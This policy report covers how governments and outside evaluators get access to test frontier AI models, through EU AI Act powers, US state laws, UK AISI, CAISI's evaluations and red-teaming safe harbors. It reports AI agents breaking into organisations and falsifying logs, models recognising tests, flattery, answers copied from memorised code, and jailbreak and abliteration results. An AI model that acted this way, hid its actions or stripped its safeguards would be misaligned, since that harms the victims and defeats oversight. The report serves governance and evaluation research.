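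Staff also have to brief ministers and answer Parliament. The Business and Trade Committee wanted to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI, business and the workforce, and its chair, Byrne, called the delayed meeting central to the evidence the committee needed. He gave no reason in his letter why AISI took almost two months to respond, but it could have been workload, the summer break or poor administration.

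After the White House's reported request to hold models back, some outsiders argued that AISI should depend less on early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, accept that testing before release has worked well, but say AISI can no longer take it for granted. They want AISI to help build a British industry of firms that test and certify AI systems. Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, could become that industry's standard tool. AISI could also help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and Britain's national accreditation body could then certify firms that met them.

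They also want AISI to do more research on subjects such as verification and ways to identify and trace AI agents. They argue that Britain could act as an honest broker because AISI doesn't belong to either AI superpower. This work would continue even if Washington or a company cut off access to the next model, and other countries could use the results.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that supporting an industry would take AISI beyond its present remit as a security research body, so ministers would have to widen its mandate. They say Inspect would also need sustained government support. Moving away from testing before release would free some capacity, but new duties could overstretch the technical staff, whom they call AISI's most critical asset. They therefore advise AISI against becoming a research funder, although it already gives out grants.

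The proposal would also give AISI its own conflict of interest if it both promoted British testing firms and judged the quality of their work. A certified firm can test an AI system that a hospital has already bought, but it would need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, and it would probably have less influence than a government institute. AISI can develop many methods on open-weight models, but it would still need the newest closed models to find out whether those methods work on them. If it gave up too much early testing, it could also lose the kind of evidence that let ministers warn businesses about Mythos Preview.

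## Access by law: the European Union, the American states and the British debate

The British and American institutes test unreleased models because developers let them. Since 2 August 2026 the European Union has been able to demand access to an AI model and fine a company that refuses. How much this improves on voluntary cooperation depends on which models the power covers, whether it applies before release, how extensive the access is and who may read the results.

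### What the European Commission can demand

In the spring of 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, still depended on companies to offer it access to their models. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*, OpenAI offered it access to its new model GPT-5.5 Cyber in May. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos Preview without getting access, and its spokesman avoided a question about whether it had asked. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reported that Anthropic had offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said access would "become mandatory" where necessary from August.

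The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on AI models in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when a company's answers don't show whether it is complying with the law, or to investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists would be the usual reason for such an investigation, but the Office can start one without it. In either case, it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.

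Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lists what the Commission can request under this provision: the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. No publicly known voluntary agreement, including METR's with Anthropic, provides that much access.

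Some of the other terms would solve problems that evaluators have met elsewhere. The Commission can order a company to stop logging its tests, which is the guarantee AISI wanted in 2024. It can also set a minimum speed and volume of use, so a company couldn't make a model look weaker by capping the testers' tokens. The regulation sets no standard deadline. Each demand has its own, and the company can ask for more time. The regulation also doesn't specify who pays for the computing.

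Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company that intentionally or negligently fails to give access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of a breach and sees an urgent risk of serious damage. Fines take longer because the company gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

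The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, but few people are qualified. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared resources, which might include free use of a company's models, and any contracts the expert has had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire all made agreements with OpenAI in November. Such ties don't automatically disqualify an expert, but evaluators mostly gain experience of unreleased models through contracts like these. The company being tested can object to an expert in writing but can't veto the appointment.

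With legal access, the Commission's experts could see more than METR does but tell the public less. They must protect the company's confidential information, and the regulation gives them no right to publish their findings or dispute redactions in public. METR can do both in its work with Anthropic.

### How far the Commission has used its powers

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on schedule a year later. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

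The AI Office still starts with cooperation. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers a "first tool of choice" and says the Office may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August.

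Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that the Commission had sent one set of requests to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers. The questions covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The Commission also sent guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation, because models had become so advanced that testing them took great expertise and time. If a company's answers fall short, the Office can conduct its own evaluation under Article 92.

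According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November about the incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations. She wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Developers must report serious incidents under the Act, and she said the two companies had done so. But the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, so a duty to report can't guarantee complete reports.

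On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So four months after the power took effect, the Commission had apparently not used it to demand access to either company's models.

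The proceedings may show whether the law covers the kind of testing that AISI does. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In October, lawyers argued that this exemption put the summer's incidents outside the Act, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

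If the lawyers are right, the Commission's access power may apply mainly to models already on sale. Testers need it least for those models, because anyone can buy access to a released model, though not to its internals. Under a narrow reading of the Act, models not meant for release, like the internal one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, would be left to voluntary investigation. If the Commission's reading prevails, developers may have to account for models they use only internally.

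### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and to try to make them misbehave, but doesn't say that outsiders must do this. Virkkunen went further in Lisbon, saying that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains a more specific commitment than the Act, but it is voluntary. The Commission endorsed it in 2025 as a way for companies to show that they comply.

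Companies that sign the Code's safety and security chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip external evaluation if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed, or if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

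Both exceptions could cover many releases. The company initially makes the safety comparison itself, and a newer model can look safer because it is better at recognising tests. Because evaluators are scarce, a company could plausibly fail to find a qualified one, and the standard for being qualified was unsettled when enforcement began. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on what independence and qualifications the Code should require of evaluators.

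The Code also requires "appropriate" access for evaluators but doesn't define it concretely. Access may qualify if it follows "best practice", "the state of the art" or a "more innovative" process. Charnock and colleagues matched these phrases to their three access levels, counting black-box access with a helpful-only model as best practice and white-box access as more innovative. A company could therefore argue that it had met its commitment without giving outsiders access to a model's internals.

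Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code and Meta has not. xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers external evaluators. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with the Act and show that they do in another way. Because it hasn't signed, Meta has not promised to use outside evaluators, but the Commission can still demand access to its models.

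### Three American state laws

American states have relied mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all apply to large frontier developers, and the first two set the revenue threshold at $500 million a year.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Main requirements | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Annual independent audits |
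| Who checks | The state's emergency office receives incident reports; the attorney general can sue | The state registers developers and can seek fines | Independent auditors, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | – |

California's law addresses outside testing directly, but it only requires companies to describe it. A large developer must explain in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its report on a new frontier model must state how far third-party evaluators took part. If this law had applied when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public might not have waited five months for Google to explain AISI's role. But a company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

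The fines are also far smaller than in Europe. For the company with a €40 billion turnover, the EU's maximum is more than a thousand times California's penalty for one violation.

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Nobody yet knows how the audits will work in practice, and auditors won't necessarily get access to a model. A compliance auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework require. For example, a company might promise in its framework that a filter will block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. The auditor would need access to the system to run its own requests through the filter, but could check the company's records of its own tests without it.

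The company's promises therefore affect how deep a compliance audit has to go. OpenAI's framework leaves outside evaluation to the company's discretion, so OpenAI could pass an audit if the auditor confirmed that it had considered outside evaluation and decided against it. A vague framework would be easier to comply with than a precise one, so audits could encourage companies to promise less unless the auditor also judges whether the framework is adequate.

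### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

The January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues would address this problem by having auditors verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against regulations and industry best practice. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its computer security and how its leaders make safety decisions. Auditors would look at misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

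The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues describe this level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. For the leading companies, they recommend the second level as a near-term goal, with auditors using more non-public information and relying less on the company's claims. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

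Access would be proportional to the level and could include model internals, the training process, records of how the company allocates computing power, and interviews with staff. Auditors would publish a summary or redacted version of their report and give the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. This would fix a weakness of current practice, in which often only the developer and the evaluator have the full report.

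Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both non-profit and commercial, to do the work. Since companies that pay their auditors can shop for lenient ones, they also want standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period before staff move between auditors and the companies they audit, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A new body, modelled on the one that oversees the financial auditors of American public companies, would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The proposal relies largely on incentives, such as insurance and government purchasing rules, to get companies to take part. Several of its contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work and influence from it, but those organisations also know best where current access falls short.

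Illinois has made audits a legal requirement before the auditing profession described in the proposal has developed. If the state's auditors work at the lowest level, the law will mainly affect companies that currently admit few outsiders. At Anthropic, which already hosts six METR staff in its offices, such an audit might reveal less than the voluntary arrangement does.

### What Washington requires

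On 9 October President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The story mentioned no statute, deadline or penalty. An American administration can bind private companies only through powers that the Constitution or Congress gives it, and a task force's statement does not create such a power by itself. The requirement may still work for a while, because developers have many reasons to keep the administration happy. But a later administration could drop it, and a company that reported late would not clearly have broken a law.

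The June executive order, with its voluntary preview, created no right to test models before release either. The export controls on Anthropic's models did not give the government a right to examine them. But the government can exchange its control over sales for access, as it did when Anthropic made its promises at the end of that dispute.

This may be more effective than the EU's fines, but it protects less against arbitrary use. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for each demand and set a deadline. The June letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern, and the government did not have to publish what it asked for in return. The arrangement also gives outside evaluators such as METR no rights of their own.

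### The British debate

Britain has had a government testing institute, AISI, for longer than any other country, but still has no law to support it. In September 2024 a bill seemed close. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) cited media reports that the government intended to make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. The think tank supported putting AISI on a legal footing but argued that it should not become a regulator, because it would then lose its standing as a trusted technical body. It also noted that some of the commitments would be hard to turn into legal duties.

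The promised bill never came, and Parliament asked about regulation again after the attack on Hugging Face. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or the government was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, had asked about regulation separately. Narayan (2026) replied to him on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not commit to any of them.

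Andy Burnham, the prime minister, went further on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He drew on a letter from AISI, which said that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails, one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.

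Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on these principles during Britain's presidency in 2027, and AISI will publish details of proposed standards before that. At home he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He did promise to pass a cyber security bill, which would make operators of essential services such as hospitals and power networks report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would also cover data centres, but the government's announcement includes no duty on developers to submit models for testing, so they could still decide whether AISI sees a model before release.

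Without a law, the government would avoid a quarrel with Washington and the companies, but AISI would have no stronger claim to the next restricted model than it had to Mythos 5.1.

### Objections to compulsion

The Blair Institute's concern about AISI's trusted position points to a real drawback of compulsion. A company that could be fined for what it disclosed would probably be less open than OpenAI was with METR. Its lawyers would check every answer, and it might keep fewer written records.

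The European experience so far offers some support for both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic had given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but according to Euronews the Office found them insufficient, so it sent formal requests. The companies' later incident reports, which the law required, still did not give the Commission a full picture. Voluntary disclosure also has gaps, since Anthropic did not notice one of its own incidents until it was preparing files for METR.

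Keeping testers separate from regulators would help only partly. Companies might stay open with AISI's testers if the testers could never pass a finding to a regulator, but then a dangerous finding would have no legal consequences. If the testers had to pass findings on, companies would soon treat them as part of the regulator. Perhaps the best compromise is a narrow duty to report the most serious findings, with everything else staying confidential. Companies can still share more than the law requires, and those that want credible reports have a reason to.

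Rules that fix technical details can also go out of date. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, dangerous models could fall below that threshold. The Blair Institute therefore recommended leaving thresholds, model access and evaluation metrics out of the main legislation. The EU did roughly this with access. Its Act names only programming interfaces and source code, the 2026 regulation adds weights and internals, and each demand can specify what that evaluation needs. However, this flexibility could also let officials under political pressure weaken the rules without a vote in Parliament.

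A developer might respond to compulsion by keeping its models out of a country, especially if the market is small. Suppose a country that provides 2% of a company's worldwide revenue copied the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide revenue. One such fine would exceed a year's sales there, so leaving might look sensible. If the country provided 20% of revenue, leaving would cost far more than the fine. The EU can probably insist without driving developers away, and most leading Western developers signed its Code. Britain has less leverage on its own.

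A law that covers only models sold in a country also wouldn't reach a model that the developer never sells there. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a British law of this kind would not have given AISI access to it. To reach such a model, the law would have to apply to any developer doing business in Britain, whichever models it sold there. Britain would then be claiming much more authority over American companies, and Trump already accuses the EU of "robbing" them with its fines.

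A regulator also needs people who can use its powers. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, compared with more than 100 technical staff at AISI. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) said the Commission was adding 38 people to the Office, though not all of them will test models. The safety inquiry alone covers about ten companies, which would leave the original unit with fewer than four people for each.

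Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". She wants the Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models, which would suit a small staff. Outside experts can add capacity if the Commission is willing to use people who have had contracts with developers.

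Access rights also don't replace willing help from a company's staff, which the investigators at OpenAI depended on. The Commission can interview employees during an investigation, and its employee-level access should let testers find some things themselves. But even if a company hands over its weights and code on time, testers could spend weeks working out what a cooperative engineer could have explained in an afternoon.

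## Testing without the company's permission

Evaluators with neither an invitation nor a legal right of access can still test whatever is publicly available. If a developer publishes a model's weights, they can test the whole finished model. CAISI, for example, regularly tests open-weight models from Chinese developers. If a developer only sells access, they can test only what paying customers can use.

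### How CAISI tests Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. DeepSeek's R1-0528 was 12 times more likely than the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material it was working on, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*. When testers used a jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

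CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking that November and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, gives the fullest account of its method. The Beijing company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on servers it rented, so Z.ai could neither watch nor limit the tests. CAISI used a compressed version, which stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own customers. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

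CAISI then combined the results into a single measure of ability. It gave each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumed that model *i* solves task *j* with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). On the scale CAISI uses in its charts, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves half the tasks of a given difficulty, a model 400 points stronger should solve ten out of eleven.

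By this measure GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and on hacking it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. On a coding test that could not have leaked into training data because CAISI had never published it, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The testing was useful even though Z.ai had no part in it.

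Later that month CAISI and AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. It did complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts.

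CAISI's newest evaluation, published on 17 September, covers GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

### Whether the comparisons are fair

CAISI ran its capability tests on the American models with their outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off, and on the Chinese models as downloaded. This is a reasonable way to measure the most each model can do, but it depends on the American companies' consent, since ordinary customers can't switch the filters off. An evaluator without CAISI's agreements would have to compare Chinese models with filtered American ones, and the gap on hacking would probably look smaller than it is.

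In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with the filters their customers face, but added none to the Chinese models, which is how they would run for someone using downloaded weights at home. The results don't show how well Z.ai protects its own online service, and CAISI warned that tests of that service might give different results.

Results also depend on which tasks testers choose. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, yet it refused none of the ten agent tasks in which CAISI asked it to build an exploit. The non-profit SaferAI reported that the model refused none of its tasks in hacking or sensitive biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Any one of these results alone could mislead a reader about how the model behaves.

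A single ability score also doesn't show how much a model's results vary between benchmarks. GLM-5.2 almost equalled Claude Mythos Preview on one set of school competition problems (98.6% to 99.5%) and beat it on another, but scored about half as much on CAISI's unpublished coding test. The number of months it seems to be behind therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks. Kimi K3's score was much less certain than the others because it was based on ExploitBench alone. The two institutes didn't name the American models they averaged, which makes those averages hard to check.

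The DeepSeek evaluation also had a political context. CAISI produced it under President Trump's AI Action Plan, and the report called Chinese models "adversary AI", according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). It found that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did, but American models were always likely to do well on that test. The politics don't make the measurements wrong. Anyone who doubts them can download the same weights and repeat the public benchmarks, which nobody can do with a pre-release test of a closed model.

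### What downloaded weights leave out

An evaluator who has a model's weights has white-box access without needing anyone's permission. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a model from its competitor Z.ai, this way. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. They also made an altered copy through "abliteration", which removes the part of a model's internal processing that leads it to refuse. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the copy refused less and still did most normal tasks. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if customers distrust open ones, but Z.ai or anyone else can check this work.

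Open models are also cheap to test. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' list prices.

The main drawback is that the testing happens after release. CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 report 22 days after the model came out, by which time anyone could have downloaded a copy. A developer that learns of a danger in a closed model can add a filter, ban users or withdraw the model. UK AISI points out that the developer of an open-weight model permanently loses these options at release, so testers can warn the model's potential victims but can't prevent the release.

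Weights also come without the developer's records. Open-source models include their code and training data, but open-weight models provide only the parameters, according to The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI*. NVIDIA lists the size, collection and labelling of the training data for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as undisclosed. Missing training data can distort a test. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had used memorised code in about 80% of the successful runs it examined in one test, as reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Without the training data, testers cannot search it for the answers before choosing their tasks, so they have to recognise memorised answers in the model's output.

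Testers may not get the weights when a model first comes out. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their assessment on 23 July and said they could run only some of their hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

### Testing through a public account

An uninvited evaluator can test a closed model only as a customer. Companies' terms of service typically forbid customers to bypass safeguards or reverse-engineer the service, but testing the strength of safeguards requires trying to bypass them. In September 2024, soon after launching o1-preview, OpenAI emailed users who had tried to make the model reveal its raw reasoning to warn them that they could lose access. Ars Technica reported that one recipient was Marco Figueroa, who ran a Mozilla programme that paid people to find flaws in AI models.

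A company can stop a test without going to court by suspending the tester's account. It may have no way of telling a researcher from a criminal, since both send the same requests. But testers who try the most dangerous things are the most likely to be suspended, so the risk of suspension discourages the tests that matter most.

Safety filters make it hard to measure what a model can do. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved the institute's hardest simulated network. AISI tested them with their hacking safeguards disabled and cautioned that the results did not reflect performance with safeguards engaged. A customer who ran the same test might see the model stop partway and learn only that the filter worked. Getting past the filter first isn't easy either, since the simple techniques that worked on GLM-5.3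 failed against safeguarded Claude models in Anthropic's tests.

Customers also can't be sure they are testing the same system from one day to the next. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing the update because it had made the model flatter its users excessively. A tester who compared results from 24 and 27 April would have been comparing two different models under the same name. Developers let programmers choose dated versions of a model, which helps, but a company can still change the filters around those versions.

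Testing through public accounts is nevertheless the right way to study the product people use. It shows whether a filter stops an ordinary criminal. For this reason, CAISI tested American safeguards in the configuration available to the general public.

### The safe harbor proposal

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed protections for people who test AI systems without the company's permission, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. One part of the proposal would protect researchers from lawsuits, and the other would protect them from losing their accounts. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

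The legal safe harbor is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. Software companies have long made similar promises to security researchers. The technical safe harbor protects researchers from losing their accounts, which could stop their work even if the company had promised not to take legal action. The company could let an independent body, such as a university, vouch for researchers in advance, or it could explain suspensions and offer a fair appeal.

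Developers can object that criminals would claim to be researchers once caught. The legal part largely avoids this problem because it covers only people who kept to the rules, which can be judged afterwards. The technical part is harder to defend, because a company that leaves a suspicious account open while it checks may be helping an attacker. Vetting by an outside body reduces this risk, but it favours testers with a university or a known organisation behind them.

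Companies and lawmakers have mostly taken up the legal half. OpenAI extended its promise to security researchers to cover academic research on model safety. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, published a standard promise that companies can adopt for AI research. Since 2022, US federal prosecutors have had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main anti-hacking law, but testing for biased or dangerous answers may not count as security research. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI safety research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the law on digital locks did not cause most of the researchers' problems, which included account bans. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act protects outside testers.

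The most detailed commitments are in the European Union's Code of Practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their released models, including the raw reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed. They also promise not to take legal action over testing or publication if the evaluators meet certain conditions, such as not disrupting the service, misusing personal data or threatening anyone with the findings. Evaluators must follow the company's procedure for reporting flaws, but the company can't use it to delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases.

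This promise goes further than the publication terms METR accepted for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only for models already on the market. Each company sets the criteria for accepting evaluators, so a tester it turns down is treated like any other customer. The promise also doesn't rule out suspending an account.

### Open models as stand-ins

Testers who can't properly examine a closed model might learn about it from an open model of similar ability. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Andrew Strait, a senior official at AISI, estimated that open models were five to seven months behind the leading systems and would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos within months. Counting five to seven months from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April gives a date between September and November.

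Other groups measured the gap differently. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The estimate for GLM-5.3 comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI.

| Open model | What the evaluator compared | Months behind | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
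| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | About 8 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

Strait's estimate held up well, and if anything was slightly cautious. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that chance could easily produce. But six to seven months before GLM-5.3's August release would be January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 probably did not fully match it on Epoch's broader measure. Irregular's finding that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios also suggests that it is better at some parts of an attack than others.

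An open model can therefore show roughly what a closed one could do half a year earlier, and let anyone practise defending against it. It may also show how dangerous a restricted model would have been if its developer had released it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, because little changed after the open release of GLM-5.3. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but admitted he was nervous about it. The comparison is flawed because Glasswing's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before GLM-5.3 came out, whereas in April attackers would have had most of those to themselves.

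Open models are much worse stand-ins for a closed model's behaviour. Whether a model deceives its overseers or recognises a test depends on how its developer trained it. Even Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, consecutive models from one company, reacted very differently to being told about a test. Testing GLM-5.3 gives almost no evidence about whether either would hide its mistakes.

Testers also depend on companies to keep releasing open models that are good stand-ins for closed ones, and companies can change their minds. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before its open release. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar model without the change. China has also proposed banning exports of some AI hacking technology. Both steps make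 sense as precautions, but testers would learn less about what closed models can do from open models limited in this way.

### What stays out of reach

None of these routes gives testers access to a model before release. AISI could not have tested Mythos 5.1 with a public account or downloaded weights, because Anthropic offered neither. An open model of similar ability might appear half a year later, but by then the leading models will have advanced. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026, failed AISI's hardest simulated network in every attempt, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved it in every completed run.

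Models that a company uses only internally are even harder for outsiders to test. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face had no public name, price or model card, so an outsider might not have known that it existed.

Incident records are available only when an incident affects someone outside the company. Hugging Face could see the break-in from its own side, but the message board, the agents' reasoning and the falsified logs were on OpenAI's computers. Hugging Face could not have found them by testing any commercially available model.
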